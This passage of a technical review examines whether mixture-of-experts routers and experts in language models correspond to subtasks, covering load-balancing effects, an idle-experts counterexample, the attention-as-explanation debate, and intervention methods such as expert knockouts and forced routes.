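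The proposed explanation is that the last layers are preparing the start of the answer, which is similar for many prompts. For example, the model began its answers to two different requests with "We need to". Removing the chat template, the fixed markers around a message, reduced the similarity. ERNIE-4.5, a model without the same kind of reasoning output, showed no comparable effect, but the two models differ in other ways. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that shared structure in the inputs also explains the standing committee that Wang, Xu and colleagues found in every domain.

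### How load balancing hides what inputs share

Training can teach a router to ignore a difference between subtasks even when the hidden states contain it. The simplified model of Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick shows how. Each hidden state is $h_i=\mu+\xi_i$, where $\mu$ is the shared component and the individual parts $\xi_i$ average to zero. For small logits $z$ and $E$ experts,

$$\text{softmax}(z)_e\approx\frac1E+\frac{z_e-\bar z}{E},$$

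where $\bar z$ is the average logit. If one averages the gate values over all tokens, the individual parts cancel and only the effect of $\mu$ remains. For example, if $\mu$ contributes logits of 0.2 and 0 to two experts, their average gate values are about 0.55 and 0.45. A balancing penalty pushes both averages towards 0.5, which requires $\mu$ to contribute the same amount to both logits. It then no longer affects which expert runs.

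What tokens have in common depends on the batch. If a small batch contains only mathematical texts, $\mu$ includes whatever distinguishes mathematics from other subjects, so the penalty works against the direction that could send mathematics and code to different experts. In a batch with both subjects, that direction varies between tokens and can still affect routing. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest this could explain the weak specialisation that Qiu and colleagues found with small-batch balancing. They add that the shared direction may change from batch to batch, which could keep the router from settling on informative directions. They did not train models to test this.

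The experiments by Qiu and colleagues do show that the effects are hard to reverse. They trained a model with 3.4 billion parameters for about 100,000 steps and changed the number of texts over which they balanced the load:

| Number of texts | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 7.383 |
| 2, then 512 after 50,000 steps | 7.322 |
| 2, then 512 after 10,000 steps | 7.283 |
| 512 throughout | 7.199 |
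| 512, then 2 after 50,000 steps | 7.373 |

Switching to 512 after a tenth of the training recovered just over half of the possible improvement. In a shorter training run, weakening the small-batch penalty to an eighth of its strength lowered perplexity only from 8.167 to 8.159. So the mix of texts in the batch matters more than the size of the penalty, and when gates don't match topics, the cause may be an early training choice.

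There is evidence from finished models that routers suppress shared directions, but it is harder to interpret. In gpt-oss-20b, which used a balancing penalty, hidden states become more alike in deeper layers, but the router responds only weakly to what they share. Trinity Mini and Moonlight, which have no such penalty, don't show this pattern, but both also used Muon, a different training algorithm. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick report in *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training* that Muon itself helps keep expert use balanced, so the missing penalty may not explain the difference.

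Muennighoff and colleagues suspected that the penalty keeps experts from specialising in domains, but they found that OLMoE predicted text better with the penalty than without it, so removing it isn't an easy remedy.

### Networks can adapt to an arbitrary router

Routing can be useful even if the router learns nothing. In *Self-Routing*, Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026) trained language models with eight experts per layer, varying only how they computed the logits. One version used a frozen random matrix. Another had no router matrix and used eight coordinates of the hidden state as logits.

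| Source of the logits | Accuracy at choosing a text's continuation | Perplexity on a word-prediction test |
|---|---|---|
| Learned router | 38.5% | 19.3 |
| Frozen random matrix | 38.9% | 20.1 |
| Eight hidden-state coordinates | 39.0% | 18.9 |
| New random logits each time | 32.8% | 35.0 |

Routing has to depend on the input consistently, but it doesn't need a learned router, because the hidden states can adapt instead. After training, the eight routing coordinates separated the tokens of different experts more clearly than other coordinates. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (Fan, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024) had earlier found that frozen routers performed almost as well as learned ones, and proposed the same explanation.

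Networks can learn arithmetic even with arbitrary routing. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) reports on small four-expert networks trained on modular addition, in which sums wrap around as on a clock. All five runs with learned routing solved the task, typically after about 10,000 passes through the data. With frozen random routing, four of five runs solved it, typically after about 27,500 passes.

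A frozen router cannot have learned to recognise a subtask. If its gates match the labels after training as well as a learned router's do, the match comes from how the rest of the network has organised the hidden states. Scoring a random router before training can't show this, because the hidden states have not yet adapted. Mohamud and colleagues didn't compare their routers with subtask labels, but their models would be suitable for this comparison.

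### Routers and experts shape each other

So far, the router has looked like a passive device that sorts hidden states. But in ordinary training it changes together with the experts, and Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, show that both learn from the same tokens. Let $r_i$ be the router's row for expert $i$, and let $w_{i,k}$ be the input weights of neuron $k$ in that expert. If a token with hidden state $h$ goes to expert $i$, the gradients of the prediction error $\mathcal L$ are

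$$\nabla_{r_i}\mathcal L=\gamma_i\,h\qquad\text{and}\qquad\nabla_{w_{i,k}}\mathcal L=\delta_{i,k}\,h,$$

where $\gamma_i$ and $\delta_{i,k}$ are single numbers. Both updates lie along the same direction, $h$. If an expert receives mostly additions, its router row and its neurons' input weights both accumulate hidden states from additions. A new addition should then get a high logit for this expert and also produce a strong response inside it.

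This derivation doesn't guarantee that the two sets of weights align, because $\gamma_i$ and $\delta_{i,k}$ can have different signs. AdamW, which Ahrac and colleagues used for training, also changes the direction of the updates by rescaling each coordinate.

The measurements support a link between an expert's router logit and how strongly it responds, but the strength of the link varies. In OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, selected experts responded more strongly to tokens for which they had higher logits. Some tokens might produce large values everywhere, so Ahrac and colleagues also matched router rows with the wrong experts in a model of their own, and found a lower correlation than for the true pairs. Results were less consistent when selected and unselected experts were compared on the same tokens. Selected experts responded more strongly in every layer of OLMoE, but in the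 other two models this was clear for only one of each expert's two input matrices.

They also tested whether OLMoE's experts use the direction that the router responds to. They kept the selected experts and their weights fixed, and removed the part of each expert's input that lies along its router row. In 15 of 16 layers, this increased the prediction error by 1.6 to 54 times the median increase across 32 control directions. In the remaining layer, the error fell slightly. So experts usually use the information that gets tokens sent to them. Part of the difference may have a simpler cause. Ye and colleagues found that routers give the most weight to dimensions with large values, so removing a router direction may delete more of the input than removing a control direction does.

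Balancing penalties complicate the link because they send gradients to every router row on every token, including the rows of unselected experts. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models with 1 billion parameters, one with the penalty and one with selection biases instead, but otherwise identical. In the middle layer, the average cosine similarity between router rows was 0.63 with the penalty and 0.18 with the biases. They conclude that the penalty reduces the differences between experts. But a component that all rows share can raise their similarity without changing which experts are selected, so the average row should be subtracted before measuring how much the experts still differ.

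A final experiment replaced the learned router with running averages. Each expert has an average of the hidden states it has received, and a new token goes to the experts whose averages are most similar to it, after a correction for balance. Training perplexity was 15.40, compared with 15.01 for a learned router with selection biases. Grouping similar hidden states can therefore replace much of what a router learns, though the averages did worse on rare words and on tokens near the boundary between experts.

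### What "only geometry" can explain

The hidden state determines the logits whether or not the gates track subtasks, so the fact that routing reflects the geometry of the hidden states doesn't by itself refute a subtask reading. That geometry can explain how the gates come to track subtasks. If additions and multiplications have different hidden states, a linear router can separate them, the experts can adapt to the two groups, and the gates will track the operation.

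Theoretical work describes a similar process. *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (2022) proves that the router learns the cluster signal in artificial data where each input contains one signal for its cluster and another for its correct label. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) proves that, after an initial exploration stage, the router sends each cluster to experts suited to it. Whether these clusters are subtasks depends on the data. If the main clusters were writing styles, the experts would specialise in styles.

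The geometric explanation would undermine a subtask reading if routers merely followed the largest differences between hidden states, whatever these were. Routers do this to some extent. Ye and colleagues identified the top-ranked expert in 31% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and layer, using only the 2% of dimensions with the largest average values, compared with at most 6% for random dimensions. But Labzin and colleagues found that in four models, the directions along which hidden states vary most recovered only 41% to 80% of the selected experts, even with as many directions as the router uses. These directions were also easier to predict from one layer to the next than the router's own, so smooth change across layers is not enough to explain why tokens follow particular expert paths.

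The groups that routers form are consistent but not sharply separated. Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, summarised the hidden states that each expert receives by 128 directions, which overlapped heavily between experts. Yet in all 18 layers they examined, across six models, the directions of the selected experts described a token better than those of other experts with a similar load. The other experts' directions typically left about 1.3 times as much unexplained. Because the loads were similar, they do not account for this difference.

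Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick conclude that understanding specialisation is at least as hard as understanding hidden states. That may be true of a full explanation, but testing one known subtask is easier. In gpt-oss-20b, one can change the operation, keep the rest of the input fixed, and measure how far the hidden state moves along the 31 or fewer directions that can affect expert selection.

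## Why a perfect match does not show that a module performs the subtask

Even if a router responds to the operation itself rather than to wording or style, the expert it selects may perform no part of that operation. Wang, Gong and colleagues prove this by constructing a network whose answers and routes are always right even though its experts do nothing.

### A network with idle experts

The network receives a number, called the state, and a request for one of several operations. It has one expert per operation and a shared path that runs regardless of which expert the router selects. The shared path computes the whole answer from the state and the request. The router always selects the expert labelled with the requested operation, and every expert outputs zero.

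Take the state 3 and four operations: add 1, double, add 4 and square. The right answers are 4, 6, 7 and 9. If the request is to double, the shared path returns 6 and the doubling expert adds nothing to it. Now an experimenter forces each expert to run in turn, without changing the request. The last column shows a second network, whose shared path outputs zero and whose experts do the work:

| Forced expert | Output with idle experts | Output with working experts |
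|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Double | 6 | 6 |
| Add 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Square | 6 | 9 |

Unless someone forces a route, the two networks give the same answers and select the same experts on every input, so no number of additional recordings of answers and routes would distinguish them.

Wang, Gong and colleagues score the forced test by its fidelity, the share of cases in which the output equals the result of the forced operation. Working experts score 1. Idle experts score

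$$P\bigl(F_I(S)=F_J(S)\bigr),$$

where $S$ is the state, $I$ is the requested operation, $J$ is the forced one, and $F_i(S)$ is the result of applying operation $i$. In the example this is 1/4, because a randomly forced expert is the requested one in a quarter of the draws.

The figure of 1/4 assumes that the experimenter picks the forced expert uniformly, regardless of the state or the request, and that the operations give different results at every state tested. If the experimenter forced the requested expert half of the time, idle experts would score at least 0.5. At state 2, doubling and squaring both give 4, so idle experts agree with the forced operation in 6 of the 16 combinations of request and forced expert, or 37.5%. The experimenter therefore has to calculate the baseline for the inputs used.

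Measuring the length of each expert's contribution would identify experts that output exactly zero, but not experts that output long vectors with no effect on the rest of the network.

### Forcing the route in trained models

The proof shows that such a network can exist, but not that training produces one. Wang, Gong and colleagues therefore trained small Transformers on a similar task with 31 states, in which arithmetic wraps around after 30. The four operations are adding 1, adding 7, doubling, and tripling then adding 5. The input gives a starting state and a series of operations, and the model predicts the state after each one. Each of the model's four layers selects one of four experts. The layers share these experts but have separate routers.

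There were three versions of the training, each with three seeds:

- **Baseline:** the model learns the task, with a load-balancing penalty.
- **Route-taught:** it also learns to select the expert labelled with the requested operation in every layer.
- **Intervention-trained:** in addition, the researchers force a randomly chosen expert in all four layers at one step of each training sequence. The model has to return the forced operation's result, although the input still requests the original operation.

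For the test, the researchers forced the model to use each of the four experts in turn, in all four layers, on at least 16,384 new contexts. The forced expert received the gate value of the expert that would otherwise have run, so only the choice of expert changed. The baseline's experts have no labels, so the researchers matched them to operations in the way that agreed best with the model's routing.

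A model that answers correctly and ignores the forced route would score 67/248, or about 0.27. This is slightly more than a quarter because some operations give the same result at a few states. At state 1, for example, adding 1 and doubling both give 2.

| Version | Training sequences | Label agreement | Fidelity, all forced routes | Fidelity, a different operation forced | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
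| Baseline | 16,384 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Route-taught | 64 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 96% |
| Route-taught | 256 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.1% |
| Route-taught | 16,384 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0% |
| Intervention-trained | 64 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 13% |
| Intervention-trained | 16,384 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

Label agreement was 1 while fidelity was only 0.37 because the model had not learned the arithmetic from just 64 training sequences. When the forced expert is the one that would have run anyway, forcing it changes nothing. The two fidelity figures imply that the model returned the right next state in only about 46% of those cases. The router had learned its labels before the model could do the operations, which is unsurprising because the input names the operation and the researchers trained the router on the labels.

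The models trained on 256 sequences come closer to the counterexample. They answered almost everything correctly and their routes matched the labels perfectly, but forcing a different expert produced that expert's operation only 75% of the time, compared with 93% for models trained on the full set. The route mostly controlled the operation in both groups, but label agreement did not reflect the difference between them because it was 1 in both.

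The baseline's experts clearly affected the output but did not correspond to the four operations, even though its fidelity of 0.25 looks like the score of idle experts. Forcing a different operation gave that operation's result in 11% of cases, compared with about 3% for a model that ignores the route. Forcing the experts matched to the requested operation spoiled about 30% of the answers. An average fidelity near 0.25 is therefore not enough to conclude that experts are idle.

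### Why the four-layer route does not credit one expert

Intervention training taught the models to follow forced routes, and they did so perfectly. It also gave them an extra correct answer for every training sequence. This probably helps explain why, with 64 sequences, they got only 13% of the final answers wrong, while the route-taught models got 96% wrong. Wang, Gong and colleagues point out that the two versions differed in both supervision and computation.

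Each forced route changed the expert in four layers at once. Forcing the expert in only one layer lowered the average fidelity of the fully trained models from 1.00 to 0.33. Fidelity was between 0.40 and 0.60 for the first layer, depending on the seed, and about 0.27 for each of the other three, which is the score of a model whose answer never changes.

The perfect score therefore applies to the whole route. The model may split an operation over several layers, with each expert doing a useful part. Or the first expert may write something equivalent to "double" into the hidden state, and attention and later experts may then carry out that instruction. In that case, forcing the route would work much like changing the request in the input, and a fidelity of 1 would not show where the model does the arithmetic.

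Individual expert choices also mattered little in models trained without route labels. Wang, Gong and colleagues replaced the selected expert with another chosen at random, in one layer at one position. This raised the rate of wrong final answers by 2 to 4 percentage points in models whose layers share experts, and by 11 to 14 points in models with separate experts for each layer.

### An operation or a list of answers

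A model can learn doubling as a list of 31 answers, but calling a module "the doubler" implies that it can double numbers it has not seen. To distinguish these possibilities, Wang, Gong and colleagues trained more models, leaving 16 of the 124 combinations of state and operation out of both the ordinary and the forced examples. For instance, the models never had to add 1 to 3 in training, although they added 1 to other states and saw the state 3 with another operation.

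The intervention-trained models had a fidelity of 1.000 on the combinations they had seen and 0.002 on the 16 withheld ones. Without forced routes, about 98% of their final answers were still wrong on sequences that used a withheld combination, and none were wrong on the rest. Models trained on all 124 combinations scored 1.000 on the same 16, so those combinations were not unusually hard.

Random guessing would have scored about 0.03. The result is probably lower because the right answer to a withheld combination is one that the model never had to give for that operation. Ordinary networks scored 0% on double addition for the same reason.

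The failure persisted with 97 and 251 states. With a quarter or half of the combinations withheld, none of 18 models scored above 0.007 on them. Larger models, more data and longer training on the 31-state task didn't solve the problem either. Across 24 runs that also varied the number of withheld combinations, the best score was 0.13, with only four withheld. Wang, Gong and colleagues say that the results are consistent with memorisation but do not identify what happens inside the model. Whatever the mechanism, high fidelity on familiar combinations is weak evidence that a route carries out a general operation.

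A name can also fail because it leaves out something about the context. Suppose that forcing the doubling route turns 3 into 6 in one context and into 10 in another. Any rule that depends only on the input number must be off by at least 2 in one of them. Wang, Gong and colleagues prove that, in general, the worst error is at least half the largest difference between results in contexts that the description does not distinguish.

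### The dispute over attention maps

Dietz and Klakow compare reading gates to highlighting the words that a Transformer attends to. Researchers debated in 2019 whether such highlights explain a model's predictions, and parts of that debate apply to gates.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studies recurrent networks that classify texts, answer questions about them or judge whether one sentence follows from another. These networks produce a hidden state for each word, then average these states using softmax attention weights. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

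Neither expectation held consistently. The average rank correlation between the attention weights and a gradient-based measure of importance ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the data sets. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the prediction. A search found many sets of weights that differed greatly from the originals but gave nearly the same output. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was".

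The correlations were higher, between 0.48 and 0.84, in simpler networks that process each word separately. In a recurrent network, the hidden state for one word also contains information about others, so a large weight on that state doesn't mean that the word itself was important.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, but the search picked new weights separately for each text. It didn't show that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that a second set of weights with the same output doesn't refute the first, because a prediction can have more than one explanation. The film reviews averaged 179 words, so many different sets of weights can lead to the same yes-or-no answer.

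"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed several checks. One was to train the same network with equal weights on all words. On a news classification task, this network's F1 was 0.960, compared with 0.964 for learned attention, so learning the weights made almost no difference. On a task of recognising diabetes from hospital notes, F1 was 0.706 with equal weights and 0.775 with learned attention. Another check was to train eight networks with different seeds, to see how much the weights vary from the seed alone.

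They also transferred attention weights to a simpler network that sees each word on its own. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the learned weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. The learned weights therefore contained useful information about the words, even though other weights could produce the same predictions in the original network.

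Alternatives are also easier to find for some tasks than for others. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that a method for training models with different attention and similar outputs worked for classification but failed for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

### Which arguments apply to gates

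Jain and Wallace's test of whether different attention weights can give the same prediction applies most directly to gates. The equivalent test for gates is to force a different route and see whether the output changes. The network with idle experts is the extreme case, in which every route gives the same output.

The reply that a prediction can have several explanations also applies here. If forcing a route leaves the answer unchanged, there are at least two possible causes: the experts are idle, or two modules can both add. Switching off both modules together helps to distinguish these cases. The network still gives the same answer if the shared path computes it, and should fail if it needs at least one of the two adders.

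The objection to searching for alternatives applies especially to large models. A layer that selects 8 of 128 experts has about 1.4 trillion possible selections, so finding one that preserves the answer would mean little. The objection is weaker when an experiment fixes the alternative in advance, for example by forcing the model to use the multiplication module on an addition problem.

Equal weights and multiple seeds are useful controls for gates as well. If a network performs just as well with every gate fixed at the same value, its learned gate values can explain little of its performance.

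The correlation with word importance has no direct counterpart for experts, because an attention weight, like a Multiplexer weight, applies to a piece of data, whereas an expert's gate applies to a function's output. The closest equivalent to deleting a word is switching off an expert.

In the block-routing network, mixed hidden states are a problem only after the first layer, because each input block holds a single digit. A comparable problem can arise for experts if an earlier layer has already computed the answer, because the hidden state then contains it before the expert runs.

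Jain and Wallace considered hard selection promising for attention because it makes the selected words responsible for the output by construction. Top-k routing is also a hard selection, but it does not guarantee that the selected experts are responsible for the output, because the bypass and any shared experts can also contribute to it.

### Named modules that do something else

A neural module network answers a question by combining modules that match the question's steps, and each module is named for its job. For example, one module might find the dogs in a picture and another might count them. The modules match the steps by design, so a researcher can check directly whether each module does its named job.

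Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, found that the modules in modular networks often do not perform their intended subtasks. The networks answered questions accurately, but the modules' intermediate outputs differed from the intended ones. This can happen when a network is trained only on final answers. For instance, if the counting module receives the whole picture, it can count the dogs itself, whatever the finding module has marked.

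Subramanian and colleagues made the modules much more faithful to their names, with little loss of accuracy, by adding supervision during training and choosing more suitable module designs. A person can check a module by seeing whether it has marked the dogs in a picture. The experts in a language model are harder to check because their outputs are vectors with no intended values to compare them with.

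## Changing the route to test what a module does

Researchers can test what an expert in a language model does by changing which experts run on a token and measuring what happens to the model's output. The main interventions answer different questions:

| Intervention | Question |
|---|---|
| Remove an expert that the router selected | Does the output depend on this expert? |
| Force an expert to run by raising its logit | Can this expert push the output in a particular direction? |
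| Swap a selected expert for a comparable one | Does it matter which expert runs? |
| Change one expert and keep later selections fixed | How much of the effect comes from later layers choosing different experts? |

An expert can have a clear effect in one of these tests and none in another. For example, forcing an expert to run may make religious words more likely, while removing it when the model processes ordinary religious text changes nothing because other experts promote the same words.

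### What it means to remove an expert

Anyone who removes an expert also has to decide what happens to its place and its gate weight. Suppose a layer selects two experts with softmax values of 0.20 and 0.10, and the next-best expert has 0.08. OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite use these values directly as weights, while Qwen3 renormalises them. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, compare four ways of removing experts. Applied to the second expert here, they give these weights:

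| Method | Weights if the model uses softmax values directly | Weights if it renormalises |
|---|---|---|
| *Nothing removed* | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| Mask the expert and let the next-best one run | 0.22, 0.09 | 0.71, 0.29 |
| Leave its place empty | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Leave its place empty and rescale the rest to 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Let the next-best one run, with the original softmax values as weights | 0.20, 0.08 | 0.20, 0.08 |

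In the first kind of model, rescaling multiplies the remaining expert's contribution by five, so the output may change a lot for reasons unrelated to what the removed expert did.

Cheng and colleagues switched off the less active half of the experts in each layer of five models. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, perplexity rose from 9 to 17 when they left the places empty, and to 258,622 when they removed the same experts but also rescaled the remaining weights. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, perplexity rose from 8.0 to between 10.9 and 11.5 with three of the methods, and to 112 with the method that used the original softmax values as weights. In all five models, the worst method was one that broke the weighting rule used in training. Removing a single expert usually changes the weights far less, but a knockout result is still hard to interpret unless the researchers state which method they used.

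### Control experts and held-out prompts

Any change to the routing may disturb the output, so researchers repeat the intervention with other experts for comparison. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* reports that blocking one expert associated with time words lowered the probability of such words by about a third, while blocking a random expert had no effect. But only about 12 of the 1,024 experts in each layer run on a token, so a random expert has roughly a 1% chance of running, and blocking one that wouldn't have run changes nothing. Blocking a random expert from among those selected for the token would be a much better control.

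Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) used that control and several stricter ones in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. They gave models prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and measured how much higher the logit of the right answer was than that of a wrong one, here "Milan". Adding noise to the subject of the sentence reduced this gap. They then restored a single expert's contribution from the run without noise and measured how much of the gap came back.

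One experiment used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert, and tested that choice on 128 others. Testing on the same facts would overstate the expert's effect, because the best of many candidates owes some of its success to luck. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one expert in layer 44 recovered 0.46 of the logit difference on the new facts, about half of what the whole layer recovered and 0.40 more than other selected experts in that layer did.

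The expert might have done well only because it had a high gate weight or a long output vector. Its advantage over experts with similar gate weights was 0.46. This fell to 0.19 when the researchers scaled the restored vectors to the same length, so output length explains only part of the advantage. Restoring the same expert's contribution from a different fact did not help.

In Mixtral, the expert chosen in the same way did worse than the other selected expert, but the selected pair together recovered more than other pairs, by 0.30 on average. The layer clearly helped with recall, although a label for either expert alone would have been wrong.

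### Forcing tokens onto another path

Ye and colleagues argued that a token's path through the experts has a single meaning. Athmaram and colleagues tested whether forcing a token onto such a path makes the output express that meaning. For each concept or format, they took a few example tokens and recorded which expert most often ranked first in each layer. They then added 8 to the logits of these experts while the model generated text, usually in layers 16 to 31 of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The router still chose the other seven experts. As a control, they gave the same boost to a path of randomly chosen experts.

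The researchers got their clearest result with colons in Python code, where a colon after a variable name introduces its type, as in "total: int". When they forced these colons onto the path that colons in clock times take, the share of digits in the output rose from 0.09 to 0.79. With a random path, the share was 0.02.

Athmaram and colleagues describe this as a 44-fold increase over the random path. But the random path produced fewer digits than the unmodified model, and the increase over the unmodified model is about ninefold. The output was mostly strings such as "188108824081", which aren't clock times. The path clearly changes the text, but its effect is better described as writing digits than as writing times.

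For religion, they built the path from Chinese words and measured its effect on English ones, so that it could not succeed just by promoting the words it came from. On 60 neutral prompts such as "Let me tell you about", the path made English religion words 7.1 times as likely as the random path did. On a second list of words they had set aside, the factor was 12.4. The religion path also beat each of 30 different random paths.

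However, the generated text hardly changed. The same was true for money. The path made money-related words 3.6 times as likely, but their share of the text stayed near 1%, no higher than with a random path.

Athmaram and colleagues suggest that formats reinforce themselves, so that once the model has written a digit, more digits become likely. Forcing the clock-time path only for the first generated token raised the share of digits to 0.21, and forcing it for the first four raised the share to 0.60. They suspect that religion words do not build on each other like this, but did not test it directly. One could insert a religion word into the text and measure whether more follow.

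Another, simpler explanation is that the increase was real but too small to see in the text. The probability of religion words rose from about 0.1% to 0.8% per token. At 0.8%, only about 15% of randomly sampled 20-token continuations would contain one, and a model that always writes the most likely token might never produce any.

Most concepts showed an even weaker effect. In a comparison of nine, religion words became 20 times as likely as with a random path, money words 6.3 times and law words 2.4 times, though there was no effect on the held-out list of law words. Medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time showed no reliable effect. Neither the rarity of a concept's words nor the distinctiveness of their representations predicted the order of the concepts.

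Forcing the religion path raised the odds of religion words about 13-fold. Forcing other paths also raised them. The nature path raised them about fivefold and made nature words less likely. The religion path therefore has a specific effect, but some of the increase may come from religion words being easy to promote.

### Expert identity and gate weight

Adding 8 to a logit multiplies its exponential by about 3,000. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an expert that ranks first without intervention has a gate weight of about 0.42, and the boost raises this to about 0.96. The other seven experts share the remaining 0.04, so forcing one expert in this way nearly removes the others.

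Giving the target expert more weight has an effect even when it already ranks first. With a boost of 6, the expert ranked first in every layer where the researchers applied the boost. Increasing the boost to 8 raised the probability of clock-time tokens from 0.14 to 0.46.

To separate the effect of which expert runs from the effect of its weight, Athmaram and colleagues forced either the religion expert or a random one to run at a range of weights. At 0.42, the religion expert made religion words 3.45 times as likely as in the unmodified model, with a 95% interval from 1.44 to 9.82. At 0.125, an even share among eight experts, it had no effect. The random expert never raised the probability above its normal level. The model renormalised the weights afterwards, so the religion expert's actual weights were about 0.55 instead of 0.42 and 0.27 instead of 0.125.

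On the held-out word list, the estimate at the realistic weight was 2.91, but its interval, 0.76 to 5.52, was consistent with no effect. The evidence is stronger at full strength, where religion words were 3.7 times as likely with the religion path as with a path of experts that run equally often, and 6.6 times as likely as with a path of experts whose outputs are of similar length. The choice of experts thus appears to determine which words become more likely, and the weight given to those experts appears to determine how much more likely the words become.

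Weighting also distorts comparisons between models. OLMoE does not renormalise the weights of its selected experts, so the boost raised their total from about 0.4 to 0.98, much as rescaling does after a removal. With this boost, the clock-time path had no effect on the share of digits. When the researchers kept the total at its usual level, the path raised the share from 0.04 to 0.28, although only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time. The religion path raised the probability of religion words only from 0.32% to 0.41% with the original boost, compared with 0.38% for a random path. With the usual total, it did not raise the probability at all.

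### Knockouts, domain experts and driver experts

Athmaram and colleagues also removed experts from the religion and clock-time paths when the router had selected them on its own. On 64 held-out prompts for each concept, they compared removing one expert in one layer with removing a matched expert from outside the path. For religion, the probability of the concept's words fell by 0.26 percentage points more than in the control, but the interval ran from a 0.62-point loss to a 0.04-point gain. Clock times showed no selective loss either.

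A knockout in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* had a far larger effect. Given the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", the model assigned "brain" a 15.6% probability of being the next word. Switching off one expert in layer 6 reduced this to 3.9%.

Several differences may explain the contrast. That model has about 80 million parameters, and each of its experts is in effect a single neuron with one input direction and one output direction. The expert had the highest gate weight in its layer, and the result is the largest reported. The researchers also did not compare switching off this expert with switching off another selected expert on the same prompt.

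In a better-controlled test from the same work, rewriting the output direction of an expert for place names lowered the probability of such names by 46% on relevant prompts and changed nothing on control prompts. Blocking the supposed experts for number words and for connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect, but those experts rarely ran on the test prompts, so the result is weak evidence about what they do.

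In larger models, removing a single expert often makes hardly any difference. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, removed up to seven of the eight experts that OLMoE selected for a token in one layer. In the five layers they tested among the first ten, removing seven raised the average prediction error by at most 0.083 nats (about 9% higher perplexity). In the last layer, it raised the error by 0.431 nats (54% higher perplexity).

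These averages hide large differences between tokens. Even in the last layer, the median increase was below 0.02 nats, while for the worst 5% of tokens it was at least 2.6 nats. A test on ordinary text can easily miss the few tokens where an expert is essential.

Engmann and colleagues also tested whether routing records predict which removals matter. In three models, they removed the selected experts with the highest and lowest values of one of four statistics, such as how often the expert runs or its average gate weight. None reliably predicted which removal would do more harm. The gate value on the token itself predicted this only in OLMoE's last layer, and only weakly.

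Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, draw a similar distinction between two kinds of expert, which can overlap. Domain experts are those the router often selects, with high certainty, for one kind of task. Driver experts are those whose logits affect the output most. They identified driver experts by slightly changing each expert's logit and measuring how far the model's predictions moved.

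They then multiplied the logits of one group by 0.8 and measured accuracy:

| Task in DeepSeekMoE 16B | Unchanged | Domain experts reduced | Driver experts reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising emotions | 60.8% | 55.3% | 51.5% |
| School mathematics | 84.6% | 81.3% | 75.8% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 47.6% | 45.5% | 47.0% |

Reducing the driver experts did more harm on two tasks and less on the third. Some of the larger effect is expected, because Hu and colleagues picked these experts for their influence on the output. They report no comparison with random experts.

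Multiplying a logit by 0.8 is also an unreliable way to reduce an expert's weight. It lowers a logit of 2 to 1.6 but raises a logit of −2 to −1.6, which gives the expert more weight. Subtracting a constant would avoid this. The distinction is still useful because it separates being selected for a task from influencing the answer.

### Inserting the routing from another text

Another kind of intervention copies router logits recorded on one text into the model while it processes another. Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) used this in *RouteVerify* to study how models judge whether a step in a mathematical solution is correct. In eight models, a simple classifier could distinguish correct from erroneous steps by their router logits, scoring between 0.80 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier that used only the words of the step scored 0.74.

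In nine models, swapping the logits between a correct and an erroneous solution shifted the judgement on average towards the label of the text the logits came from. The shift was larger than with random noise of the same size. One possible explanation is that the logits transferred information about correctness.

A disturbance that merely makes the model less certain could have the same effect. Suppose the score for "incorrect" is −1 on the correct solution and +1 on the erroneous one. If the intervention halves both scores, the first rises and the second falls by 0.5, so each solution's score moves towards the opposite label.

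Du and colleagues inserted two sets of router logits into the same text, one from a correct step and one from an erroneous step of another problem. Across all layers, the erroneous step's logits produced a reliably higher score for "incorrect" in only one of the nine models. Replacing whole hidden states in one layer instead produced a clear difference in eight models, and replacing the experts' combined output did so in five. The method can thus detect information about correctness, but changing the router logits rarely transferred it.

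Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*, separate a change in routing from a change in content. They ran each question with and without a worked example in the prompt, and split the resulting change in a layer's expert output into two parts:

$$\Delta=\underbrace{\sum_i(g_i'-g_i)\,E_i(h)}_{\text{different gates, same content}}+\underbrace{\sum_i g_i'\,\bigl(E_i(h')-E_i(h)\bigr)}_{\text{same gates, different content}}$$

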